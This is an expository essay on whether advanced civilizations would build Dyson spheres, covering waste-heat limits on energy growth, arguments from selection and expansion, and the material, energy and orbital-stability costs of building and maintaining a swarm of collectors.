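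P = P☉ × [(1 + ΔT/T)⁴ − 1],

where P☉ is the sunlight that Earth absorbs and T is the present average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin. For a small warming, this is close to 4P☉ΔT/T. A warming of 1 kelvin takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts. Von Hoerner's figure was 2.1 × 10¹⁵, and either way the answer is about 100 times the energy people use now.

This heating is separate from the greenhouse effect and is currently tiny. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

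The table shows how long growth could continue before this heat caused each of four levels of warming. The times come from the formula above and start from 2025 energy use. The last column uses Gurovich's straight line.

| Warming | Heat needed | At 1% a year | At 1.4% | At 2% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ W | 450 years | 320 years | 230 years | 6,900 years |
| 6 K | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ W | 630 years | 450 years | 320 years | 43,000 years |
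| 12 K | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 710 years | 510 years | 360 years | 89,000 years |
| 42 K | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 850 years | 610 years | 430 years | 360,000 years |

Balbi and Lingam explain why three of these levels matter. Ecological models suggest that rapid warming of 6 kelvin could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 kelvin, large areas would be too hot for humans and most other mammals to survive. At about 42 kelvin, a planet like Earth could begin to lose its oceans, as water vapour rose high into the atmosphere and escaped to space. This threshold depends least on the biology of Earth's species, so it applies best to other inhabited planets with oceans.

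Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth of 1% a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable about 1,000 years after exponential growth begins. For humans, they place that beginning around 1800, when energy use was less than a twentieth of what it is now. Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe the estimate as 1,000 years from today, but growth of 1% a year from the present level leaves between 630 and 850 years, depending on the threshold.

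These times are probably too long, because the formula assumes that the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity stay the same. Melting ice would darken the surface and warmer air would hold more water vapour, and both would add to the warming. But this error does not change the dates much. If each degree of warming took half as much heat, growth of 2% a year would reach every threshold 35 years sooner.

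### Solar panels and sunshades

Solar power heats the planet less than fuels or reactors do, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. A panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and a perfectly black panel reflects none, so for every 100 watts of sunlight the panel absorbs, the planet absorbs about 30 watts more.

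A civilization that ran entirely on such panels could therefore collect about three times as much power for the same warming. At 2% growth, that would delay the 12-kelvin threshold by about 60 years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that the panels would by then intercept 40% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Panels as reflective as the ground would cause no warming, but at growth rates of 2% to 2.6% they would cover the whole planet between about 2350 and 2460.

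People could also cool the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, shades in space and moving the planet to a wider orbit. These measures would add little time if energy use kept growing. If a shade blocked all the sunlight, machines could give off 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, the amount of sunlight that Earth now absorbs, while keeping the planet at today's temperature. Energy use growing at 2% a year would reach that level in about 440 years, only 80 years after it would reach the 12-kelvin threshold without a shade.

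A species might tolerate the heat. Mullan and Haqq-Misra consider people who live entirely in air-conditioned buildings, and machines might work on a planet too hot for animals. But if their only energy source were the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, they would be using all of it by about 2470 at 2% growth a year.

### An end to growth, or a move into space

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes for a civilization that approaches the heat limit. It can keep growing and die out, stop growing, or move its energy use into space, which is the only one of the three that leads towards a Dyson sphere.

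Mullan and Haqq-Misra lean towards the view that the heat limit ends growth. They suggest that Type I may be unsustainable, and that every other civilization has either avoided it or failed to survive it. This would be true only if every growing civilization reached the heat limit before it could run industry away from its planet.

The human example suggests that a species can start moving industry into space before its waste heat overheats its planet. When people launched the first satellite in 1957, the heat from their energy use was warming Earth by only about two-thousandths of a kelvin. At recent growth rates, they have several more centuries to develop industry in space. A civilization can put factories and computers in orbit without first making another planet habitable, which Balbi and Lingam point out might take up to 100,000 years, or reaching the nearest stars, which they say would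 take a chemical rocket about as long.

Gurovich uses the heat limit as one of three independent arguments against Dyson spheres. The limit counts against them only if growth stops before industry leaves the planet. (The third argument, from Haqq-Misra and colleagues, is that no machine can turn all of a star's light into useful work. That is true, but a swarm that wasted half the light it collected would still be a Dyson sphere.)

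The opposite reading, that heat drives industry off the planet, holds only if people want far more energy than they use now. At the 12-kelvin threshold, ten billion people would each use about 2.2 million watts, more than 900 times today's average. A population with modest needs would never get near that threshold. Kopparapu and colleagues imagined 30 billion people living comfortably, and their energy use would warm the planet by about 0.04 kelvin.

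Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe ten scenarios for around the year 3000. Only the civilization in Deus Ex Machina uses more energy than could be used on Earth without overheating it. The civilization in Sword of Damocles uses the second most, and it would warm Earth by less than 0.4 kelvin even if it used all its energy there.

Collecting energy in space avoids the planet's heat limit only if the energy is also used there, because a satellite that beams power to a city heats Earth just as a reactor in the city would. Computing is easy to move because a data centre in orbit has to send back only its results. A factory could send back finished goods, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest putting heavy industry on an uninhabited "service world" such as Mercury. Heating, cooking and most travel happen where people live, so they would have to stay within the planet's limit unless the people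 moved too.

The move must also be affordable. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* calls solar collection in space the "obvious next step" if AI's demand for energy keeps growing. One of its two authors works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from such a move. The paper does not estimate the cost, and if energy in space cost much more than energy on the ground, people might accept the limit and use less.

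Even if a civilization moved its existing industry into space, most of the growth in Dyson's argument would still be to come. The 12-kelvin threshold is about ten doublings above humanity's present energy use, and the Sun's output is another 34 doublings above that. Overheating at home could explain the move, but not why the civilization would then make its industry billions of times larger.

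## Does selection favour expansion, and is one expander enough?

Selection could explain continued growth in space without assuming that most people want it. If a few lineages keep spreading and pass the habit on, they can come to make up most of the population, however rare they were at first. Michael Hart argued that one expanding culture could fill a galaxy even if every other culture stayed at home. Together these arguments make a good case that expanders would hold most of the occupied stars. They give much less support to the claim that spacefaring species generally expand, or that expanders enclose their stars.

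### What selection needs

Selection happens when members of a population differ, pass on their differences, and spread at different rates because of them. Genes are the familiar example, but customs, religions and computer programs can also undergo selection, because people and machines copy them and some versions spread faster than others.

Suppose that one person in a million belongs to a lineage that keeps moving into new habitats, and that this lineage grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else. Over t years, the ratio of its members to all other people grows by a factor of about e^(0.001t). The lineage reaches half the population when that ratio has risen a millionfold, which takes ln(1,000,000)/0.001, or about 14,000 years. After another 14,000 years, only one person in a million is outside it. The starting share makes little difference, since a lineage that began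 at one in a billion would reach half in about 21,000 years.

This calculation assumes that the children of expanders are always expanders. Let s be the lineage's advantage in yearly growth and m the share of its members who give up expanding each year. If nobody joins from outside, the lineage's share of the population, x, follows

dx/dt = sx(1 − x) − mx,

and settles at 1 − m/s. With an advantage of 0.1% and a yearly loss of 0.02%, expanders level off at 80% of the population. If one in a thousand gives up each year, the loss cancels the advantage and expanders never become common.

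In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) applies this reasoning to the small families that have slowed human population growth. Few people want as many descendants as possible. They want sex and they want to raise children, and contraception lets them have sex without having children. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stopped changing, a stronger desire for children or an aversion to birth control would spread through genes or culture. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and averaged nine children per woman in the mid-20th century. If all those children had survived, stayed in the sect and raised families of the same size, such a group could have grown from one in a million to half of an otherwise steady population in a little over nine generations.

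Hutterite families have since become much smaller. Falling birth rates do not prove that growth is over, because selection could reverse the decline, but only if the habit of having large families lasts for many generations.

The light cage, which rules out endless exponential growth in space, also limits what selection can do. If two lineages spread through separate regions of empty space, each fills a sphere whose volume is proportional to the cube of its speed. A lineage that moves 79% as fast as another fills about half as much space, and that ratio stays constant over time. A small advantage in speed becomes decisive only when the lineages compete for the same stars.

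### What a frontier rewards

The economist Robin Hanson analysed such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumes that colonies want different things and are free to pursue them, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, and that settlers have been spreading for a long time. Under these assumptions, the colonies at the front descend from those that kept up the highest average speed, counting the time spent at each stop, whatever the founders wanted.

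If each voyage covers a distance x, and T years pass between one landing and the next, the frontier advances at x/T. To stay at the front, a colony must found at least one new colony on average:

G = R/(C × A) ≥ 1.

Here R is the quantity of resources the colony has gathered for launching ships, C is the quantity needed for each ship, and A is the number of ships that must set out for one to arrive. At the highest speed that colonies can sustain, G is exactly 1. If more than one ship usually arrived, a colony could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, lose more ships, and still get ahead of its rivals.

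Losses between stars therefore cancel out growth at the stars, and a colony might launch a trillion ships for one to survive. If the danger is the same in every light-year, halving a ship's risk of destruction per light-year would cut the number of launches needed to a million. Hanson concludes that colonists would be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each of the tougher ships.

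A race to settle new stars gives colonists a reason not to build Dyson spheres. Suppose one lineage spends 1,000 years at each star and then launches ships that travel 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light. It advances 10 light-years every 1,100 years. A second lineage stays 3,000 years at each star to enclose it. With the same ships, it advances 10 light-years every 3,100 years and soon finds settlers at every star ahead of it. To keep up, it would have to use the extra energy to fly 30 light-years at a time.

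Hanson argues that collecting most of a star's light may take too long to earn an acceptable return. Colonists who fell behind would be as hurried as their ancestors and would try to catch up with the front, so they would have little interest in slow projects either. Enclosing a star means lingering, and in another essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson says that competition should push colonists towards the fastest growth they can manage, because others will outnumber those who "travel too slow, linger too long, or choose not to replicate".

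Hanson's model covers less of what happens after the front has passed. He acknowledges that slower waves of settlers might follow and use what the first wave left, which could include most of the starlight. He also does not model how the colonists' preferences might drift, although a steady loss of interest in expansion could cancel the advantage of speed.

*Space races* also raises the difficulty that selection needs many generations. If settlers cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in steps of 10 light-years, they establish about 10,000 generations of colonies, which gives faster lineages plenty of time to take over. But if the first civilization sends ships directly to distant targets, there may be only a few generations, and the founders' plans may matter more than competition among their descendants.

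### One exception among many

Hart's argument does not depend on competition. In 1975 he considered the suggestion that extraterrestrials are absent from Earth because they have no interest in coming. He wrote that this might explain why the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, and their descendants one or two thousand years later might have felt differently. Even if they never changed their minds, we would still need to explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

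Hart's argument is the basis for what Wright and colleagues call the monocultural fallacy, the mistake of expecting every culture of every species to behave alike throughout its history. Even a single species has more than one culture. Most Europeans before the 15th century had no desire to cross the Atlantic, but small groups crossed it on two occasions.

The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. If each of N independent cultures has a probability p of expanding, the probability that at least one does is

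1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 500 cultures has a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that at least one does is about 99%. Hart's point about time works the same way. A culture that lasts a million years, with a fresh 1% chance of starting to expand every thousand years, will almost certainly do so.

Nobody knows the value of p. If it were one in 10,000, the chance that any of the 500 cultures expanded would be only about 5%. The result also depends on the cultures being independent. In every row of the table below, each culture considered alone has a 1% chance of expanding.

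| Number of cultures | How their behaviour is linked | Chance that at least one expands |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Independent | 99% |
| 50 | Independent | 39% |
| 10 | Independent | 10% |
| 500 | Ten groups of 50, with everyone in a group doing the same | 10% |
| 500 | An even chance that one obstacle stops them all; otherwise independent, at 2% each | 50% |
| 500 | All do the same | 1% |

Cultures could act alike without communicating. All of them live under the same laws of physics. If nobody can build a ship that survives the voyage to another star, it makes no difference how many cultures try. Cultures of one species also share a biology and a history. The monocultural fallacy is a good objection to explanations based on taste or custom, which vary, but a weaker objection to those based on an obstacle everyone would face.

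Wright and colleagues say that if there have been only a few spacefaring species, this amounts to Hart's own conclusion that intelligent life is rare. This is a fair defence of Hart, who wanted to explain why nobody is here, but it does not support the claim that spacefaring species expand. If the galaxy has only ever held ten independent cultures, each with a 1% chance of expanding, there is about a 90% chance that none of them did.

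In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (June 2026), the astronomer David Kipping applied Hart's reasoning to the whole universe. His model needs only three numbers: how often expansion begins, how fast it spreads, and the earliest date it could have begun. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and could have begun as early as 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch for every million galaxies, or about one for every 100 quadrillion stars, is enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one launch for every billion galaxies would be enough.

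Kipping describes the model as extremely simple and intends it as a baseline for more detailed work. It assumes that expansion never stops or slows. One expanding species is therefore enough only if its descendants keep expanding for billions of years, which again depends on whether they inherit the tendency to expand. Self-replicating probes might manage this better than living settlers. Kipping notes that machines depend less on finding habitable worlds, and they can also check their copies for errors. But the model requires only that regions overtaken by expansion stop producing observers like us, so the machines might leave almost all the starlight unused.

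The charge of monocultural fallacy also applies to Dyson's 1960 claim that any intelligent species should end up enclosing its star. If it is implausible that every culture stays at home, it is just as implausible that every culture expands. Hart's argument supports the existence of at least one expander if there are enough independent cultures, but it gives no reason to think that any particular species, including ours, will expand.

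### Stopping expanders before they leave

Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could permanently prevent selection from favouring expanders. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone accepted and enforced.

Bostrom also fears that competition among future minds could favour those that work without rest or pleasure, or even those that have no conscious experience. A country that taxed or banned such minds would lose ground to countries that allowed them, so selection would continue among countries. A singleton has no rivals, so it could hold such minds back without losing ground. Hanson (2008) likewise writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. He notes that biologists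 can explain so much through selection because coordination in nature rarely extends beyond a body or a tribe.

Wright and colleagues argue that the speed of light makes such unity impossible between stars. Radio can help hold a planet together, but no ruler could control colonies so distant that messages take longer than a lifetime to arrive, or longer than a culture takes to change. Wright and colleagues expect settlers to form a "supercivilization", many separate cultures with a common origin and no common policy. Faster-than-light travel would undo this argument, but nothing in known physics suggests that it is possible.

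Bostrom suggested how a singleton could keep distant settlers to a common policy without having to exchange messages. It could build them with a basic desire to obey its laws, and one of those laws could require them to give the same desire to any offspring or machines they made. The singleton could also delay expansion until it knew how to do this reliably.

To settle 100 billion stars with only a 1% chance that any colony starts out disloyal, the singleton must keep the failure rate below one in ten trillion per colony. Software can be copied that accurately, because error-correcting codes can make mistakes as rare as the designer wishes, but learning is harder to control. Bostrom doubts that even an advanced society could foresee every way minds might change as they grow, improve themselves and influence one another, unless it banned nearly all change. Settlers who live for millions of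 years far from home would have many chances to change.

The colonies could police one another. If one began to expand without permission, a neighbour 10 light-years away could notice after 10 years and send ships at a tenth of the speed of light, which would arrive a century later. Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) mentions a similar proposal by Parkinson, in which compact civilizations contain would-be empires. Policing would work only if the neighbours remained loyal and the rebels did not escape before the ships arrived.

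A singleton that never leaves its planetary system could govern despite the limit of the speed of light. Light crosses Earth's orbit in 17 minutes and Neptune's in a little over eight hours, so one government could keep watch over everyone and stop ships from leaving. It might ban interstellar travel and still build a Dyson sphere to use all the star's energy at home, or it might decide that its citizens had enough energy without one.

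Singletons do not fully answer Hart's argument, because each species would need to form its own before its first ships left. If one singleton tried to hold back every other species, it would have to send machines to their stars, and so would itself expand. Wright and colleagues make a similar point about machines that a species might send to destroy life throughout a galaxy.

A civilization might also expand before it unifies. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects civilizations to compete for resources until the most technologically advanced becomes a singleton. The first to spread would gain an advantage by reaching resources first. On this view, a civilization that waited until it could control its settlers, as Bostrom suggests, would risk losing the galaxy to one that did not.

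### Minds that outgrow competition

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that advanced civilizations would have no motive to spread. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps occupying more space, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to make better use of what it has. He thinks people who expect machines to replace biological humans should also expect biological motives to fade. Machines would have no genes to pass on, and might not need large families or territory.

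In his view, living things fill every available niche because of natural selection, and neither life nor intelligence requires it. He is right, and this is a good objection to treating expansion as a law of life. But selection does not require genes, or even a desire to spread. If one program makes more copies of itself than another, it becomes more common. Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. He thinks minds running as software could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double in days, which would make selection much faster than it is among animals.

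Ćirković suggests that other evolutionary mechanisms might replace natural selection. One is Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits that their parents acquired during life. That would change where new traits come from, but a trait that helped its bearers spread would still become more common. Another is genetic drift, in which traits become more or less common by chance. Drift weakens as a population grows, so it would do little to stop expanders in a population of billions. It could matter much more if a civilization consisted of only a few minds, and Ćirković allows for a civilization that is a single mind.

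He also regards Hanson's race for the stars as close to a *reductio ad absurdum* of expansion. If humans can already see how wasteful the race would be, he argues, more advanced civilizations would choose another path early in their history. But seeing the waste is not enough to prevent it, because a colonist who holds back may lose the next star to someone who doesn't. The colonists would need an enforceable agreement. Some of the limits in his city-state are also self-imposed, and the civilization would need something like Bostrom's singleton to maintain them.

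Others have argued that selection favours restraint. Carl Sagan and William Newman wrote in 1983 that warlike civilizations would destroy themselves before they could colonize much of the galaxy. They added that every state and individual among the survivors would have to be peaceful, the kind of uniformity that Hart had called implausible. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that civilizations would survive only if they replaced material growth with other goals. Selection can remove civilizations that exhaust their resources or fight to extinction. But a lineage that spreads peacefully, and leaves each star before it runs short, escapes both dangers and will outnumber lineages that never leave.

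*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that evolution could favour cooperation over expansion. Cooperation helps a group agree on limits, but it can also help them build ships. Diminishing returns may leave each settler with little to gain from another star. But selection favours lineages that leave more successors, so a lineage that keeps founding colonies will become more common even if its settlers gain little.

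Ćirković argues against galactic empires, and his argument applies much less to Dyson spheres. He defines an advanced civilization as one that would use all the energy resources of its own planetary system, which makes it Type II on Kardashev's scale. A city-state of this kind could stay at one star for billions of years and use all the star's light.

### What human history can show

Those who expect expansion cite historical examples such as the migrations out of Africa and the European voyages to the Americas, but Ćirković argues that colonial expansion has been the exception. He counts no more than two dozen imperial powers, from Assyria to the modern United States, against countless city-states in Greece, India, Mesopotamia, Italy and Central America. He calls this his weakest argument, and adds that historical arguments for expansion are equally weak.

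Counting how many states became empires also doesn't show whether selection favours expansion, because empires can rule a large share of the world's people even if very few states ever become empires. Rome and Han China together probably ruled more than a third of the people on Earth 2,000 years ago.

The answer can depend on which historical example is chosen. In the early 15th century, China's Ming dynasty sent large fleets as far as East Africa, then ended the voyages after 1433. Europe had no central ruler who could stop voyages for everybody, so Columbus could find support in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. The comparison seems to confirm that political unity suppresses expansion and division allows exceptions, but it rests on only two cases, and Spain and Portugal were themselves states strong enough to organize voyages.

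In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning examines how scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence use such examples. She finds that they tend to rely on single cases where historians and anthropologists would compare many cultures. They also extrapolate more and are more willing to assume that societies develop according to general laws. She warns that when they plot historical milestones on a graph to predict the future, they may have chosen events that fit the curve they expected.

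Scholars have no agreed theory of why some civilizations explore and conquer while others do not. Denning cites the archaeologist Bruce Trigger, who found important similarities and differences among seven early civilizations and concluded that societies neither converge on a single pattern nor develop purely by accident. Denning also describes research suggesting that people took up farming and settled in larger groups because a changing environment made their earlier, preferable way of life impossible. If so, the rise of civilization may have been a last resort, and its history is a poor guide to what societies do when they have a choice.

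Denning regards scientists' bold guesses as legitimate in a field where a discovery could eventually test them, and sees them as complementary to historians' work. Some astronomers have taken up similar criticisms. In an essay for the Planetary Society, Wright (2017) suggests that people who talk about colonizing the galaxy are probably picturing the *Mayflower* settlers and Columbus.

Lempert, in *Prime Directives and Colonial Time-Knots in SETI*, notes that anthropologists in the 1980s compared space travel with earlier human migrations, including the Polynesian voyages across the Pacific. The ancestors of the Polynesians reached Tonga and Samoa nearly 3,000 years ago, then went little farther for more than 1,500 years. Their descendants eventually settled islands as distant as Hawaii, Easter Island and New Zealand. An observer might have concluded during the pause that expansion had ended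 for good, or a few centuries after it resumed that it had never stopped.

These cases all involve humans, who share a biology and live on one planet, so none is an independent test of what other species do. The migrants also found air, water and food wherever they landed. History does show that human cultures differ in how readily they expand, which provides the variation that selection needs. It also shows that the same culture can change, which makes it less certain that descendants will keep expanding.

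### Three different claims

People who argue from selection often treat three different claims as one: that most civilizations expand, that most occupied stars belong to expanders, and that expanders capture all their star's light.

Selection gives almost no support to the claim that most civilizations expand. Species that arise around different stars do not compete until one reaches another, and before then nothing removes the ones that stay at home. Free competition within species might turn many of them into expanders, but a species could also prevent that while it still lived around one star. The share of civilizations that expand could be nine in ten or one in a million.

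The claim that most occupied stars belong to expanders is much stronger. Suppose that 999 civilizations out of 1,000 never leave their own star, while the other settles a million. More than 99.9% of occupied stars then belong to one civilization's descendants. This requires only that at least one civilization spreads widely and that its colonies survive. The colonists may later stop expanding, and most occupied stars would then belong to people whose ancestors expanded but who no longer do.

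Whether expanders capture all their star's light depends on where they live. On a frontier with empty stars ahead, selection in Hanson's model favours those who take what they can gather quickly and leave. Once every star within reach has settlers, a lineage can grow only by getting more from the star it already has. If its members compete freely, and more energy lets them support more descendants or copies of themselves, those who build more collectors will become more common. This competition could continue until collectors intercept nearly all the starlight.

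This is the best evolutionary argument for a Dyson sphere, and it applies just as well to a species that cannot reach other stars, provided that its members keep competing for energy. But a government could also limit that competition most easily within a single planetary system, where orders take hours to arrive instead of years. Selection would favour building a Dyson sphere only as long as nobody had both the power and the wish to stop it.

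## What it would cost to build and keep a swarm

Competition for starlight can produce a Dyson sphere only if each new collector is worth the resources it takes to build and maintain. An early collector could gather as much energy within months as it took to make and launch, and Mercury alone contains enough material to surround the Sun. Keeping a swarm intact is harder, because its parts would destroy one another if nobody steered them. The last collectors would also gather far less energy than the early ones, because the rest of the swarm would shade them.

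### A planet's worth of collectors

Dyson's habitable shell used up Jupiter, at about 2,000 kilograms per square metre. A swarm that only collects energy can be much lighter. If its collectors weigh 1 kilogram per square metre and cover a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, their total mass is

4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)² × 1 kg/m² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ kg,

or about 85% of Mercury's mass. The area shrinks with the square of the distance, so at Mercury's distance the same collectors would take only 13% of the planet.

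Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, place their swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun and turn half the planet into collectors. This would provide 3.92 kilograms of material per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. They think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over rigid struts, is more likely. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, considers silicon solar panels 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The panels would convert 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and, according to pv magazine, cover 22% of the sphere. The lightest possible collector would weigh about 0.8 grams per square metre, according to an estimate in Wright's 2020 review, because sunlight would blow away anything lighter.

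| Design | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Mass per square metre | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest possible film | 1 | 0.8 g | 2.2 × 10²⁰ kg, a quarter of the dwarf planet Ceres |
| Light collectors near Mercury | 0.39 | 1 kg | 4.2 × 10²² kg, 13% of Mercury |
| Peters's panels (22% of the sphere) | 2.13 | 0.46 kg | 1.3 × 10²³ kg, 40% of Mercury |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors | 0.39 | 3.9 kg | 1.7 × 10²³ kg, half of Mercury |
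| Light collectors at Earth's distance | 1 | 1 kg | 2.8 × 10²³ kg, 85% of Mercury |

The comparison with Mercury doesn't account for what the planet is made of. Only about 30% of Mercury is rock, and roughly a quarter of that rock is silicon. Peters's panels would need about five times as much silicon as the rock contains, so the builders would have to mine a larger planet or use iron mirrors instead.

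### How soon a collector pays for itself

At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre receives about 1,360 watts of sunlight. A collector that turns 20% of it into electricity yields 272 watts. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so a collector weighing 1 kilogram per square metre would take about nine hours to generate the energy for its own launch, if the launch were perfectly efficient.

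Getting the collector into place takes more energy. To reach Earth's distance from the Sun, it would have to leave Mercury at about 10.5 kilometres a second, which takes 55 megajoules per kilogram, or two days of the collector's output. It would then need another push to stay there, perhaps from the pressure of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this extra energy use by leaving their collectors near Mercury's orbit.

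Manufacturing a collector would probably take much more energy than launching it. If manufacturing took 3 gigajoules per square metre, roughly what silicon panels have required on Earth, the collector would generate that much energy in four months. That figure excludes the energy needed for mining, factories, steering, and transmitting the power to its users. But even if the total were ten times higher, a collector would generate that much in three and a half years and could then run for decades.

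Labour is a much greater obstacle than energy. If one worker could look after a square kilometre of collectors, a complete swarm at Earth's distance would need more than 30 million workers for every person alive today.

### Factories that build factories

Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme needs almost no human workers. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it is made into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can launch more material.

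Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power. A tenth of that power lifts material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost. Half the material can be made into working collectors, which takes five years.

A rough calculation shows why construction would be so fast. In constant sunlight, the first square kilometre of collectors would supply 3 gigawatts, enough to lift 33 kilograms of material a second. In five years, that would provide enough material for about 670 square kilometres more. If the area kept growing 670-fold every five years, it would cover the whole sphere in about 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 31 years and 85 days, with most of Mercury dismantled in the last four years. Even if each collector took ten times as much energy to build, the work would take only about 45 years.

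Heat is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, but their scheme would overheat the rest of the planet too. For every joule it uses to lift material, nine go into processing and losses. Averaged over Mercury's whole mass, those nine joules come to at least 49 megajoules per kilogram, more than enough to vaporize rock. If the machines released all this heat on the planet and kept its surface at 1,000 kelvin, dismantling it would take more than 100,000 years. To finish in decades, they would have to do most of the processing in orbit, where there is room for much larger radiators. Even the slower method would take only a small fraction of a star's lifetime.

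The scheme depends above all on automation, which Armstrong and Sandberg list in their abstract among its technological assumptions. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including making things that copy themselves, as bacteria and oak trees do. They also assume that machines can take over any task, including building new factories. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to work out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They acknowledge that it is much harder to estimate when, or whether, anyone could build such machines.

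Automation would have to be complete. If one-millionth of the collectors' mass, perhaps the computer chips, had to come from Earth, rockets carrying a million tonnes a year would take about 165 million years to deliver it.

### Why a single shell fails

A solid shell would avoid the need to steer many separate collectors, but it would drift into its star. Gravity would not keep it centred, and Wright's 2020 review shows that sunlight would not either, because its pressure on a closed shell cancels out. Thrusters could hold the shell in place for a while. But a shell as heavy as Jupiter, resisting the pull of a Jupiter-sized planet one Earth–Sun distance away, would use up its entire mass as propellant within a few hundred years, even if the Sun's whole output powered the thrusters.

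The shell would also buckle under the star's gravity. Wright calculates that a shell 10 metres thick, with the density of water, would need to be about a billion times stiffer than carbyne, a form of carbon and the strongest known material. A thicker shell of lighter material would not need to be as stiff, but at 100 kilometres thick it would outweigh the Sun and buckle under its own gravity.

*Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) describes an exception to the problem of drift. In a system of two stars, a shell around the less massive one can stay in place if that star has less than a ninth of their combined mass. The star inside exerts no net pull on the shell, but both orbit the larger star, and their shared motion can keep them together after a small disturbance. The calculation leaves out the strength of the material, so the shell could still buckle. The shell would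 also miss most of the system's light, because an ordinary star that much less massive than its companion is hundreds or thousands of times fainter.

Very thin mirrors could hover instead of orbiting, with the pressure of sunlight balancing gravity. A perfect mirror near the Sun would need a mass of 1.53 grams per square metre to do this. A single hovering mirror is not stable, because both forces weaken with distance at the same rate, so nothing brings it back if it drifts. But McInnes (2026) showed in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* that a dense cloud of mirrors can steady itself. A mirror that drifts outwards has more of the cloud between it and the star, so it receives less light and gravity pulls it back. One that drifts inwards receives more light, which pushes it back out. The result applies to small disturbances in an idealized, uniform cloud, and light scattered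 between the mirrors could upset the balance.

### A swarm that nobody steers

Ordinary collectors would orbit the star at tens of kilometres a second, and a collision at that speed would shatter them. Each fragment could then destroy another collector, so a few collisions could set off a chain reaction. Engineers already worry about this happening to satellites around Earth.

Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimated how quickly such a cascade would destroy a swarm. If the orbits point in random directions and the swarm fills a thick shell around the star, the average time before a collector is hit is roughly

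t ≈ (orbital period)/(2πF),

where F is the covering fraction. At Earth's distance this is about two months for a complete swarm, 16 years for one that covers 1% of the sky around the star, and 160,000 years for one that covers a millionth.

The cascade itself can be much faster because the earliest collisions fill the swarm with fragments. The table gives Lacki's figures for swarms at the distance where starlight is as strong as sunlight on Earth.

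| Swarm with random orbits | Average time before a collector is hit | Time for the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Complete swarm around a red dwarf | 18 hours | 10 minutes |
| Complete swarm around a star like the Sun | 2 months | 2 days |
| Complete swarm around a red giant | 8.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 340 Earth-sized objects around a star like the Sun | 1 million years | 41,000 years |

Sensible builders would plan the orbits rather than leave them random. But any two circular orbits of the same size around a star cross at two points, so collectors on them would have to take turns passing through those points. Lacki's safer design gives each ring of collectors its own distance from the star, so the rings do not cross. It also tilts each ring only slightly relative to its neighbours, so collectors in neighbouring rings move in nearly the same direction.

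Even this arrangement would not last without maintenance. The gravity of planets or companion stars could make orbits cross within a few million years, and light pressure would also disturb them. According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), a complete swarm "would immediately self-destruct" once its orbits became random.

Maintaining the swarm need not take much of its energy. If collectors lasted 100 years and replacing them took 3 gigajoules per square metre, the work would use about 0.4% of the swarm's output. But the society or its machines would have to keep doing it for as long as the swarm existed, and if the society lost interest and the work stopped, the collectors would eventually be reduced to dust.

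### The effect on inner planets

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would radiate some of its waste heat inwards. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters calculated that a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 kelvin. His partial swarm would warm it by less than 3 kelvin, which people could perhaps offset. Only a partial swarm could therefore fit his conclusion, reported in *pv magazine*, that a swarm beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life.

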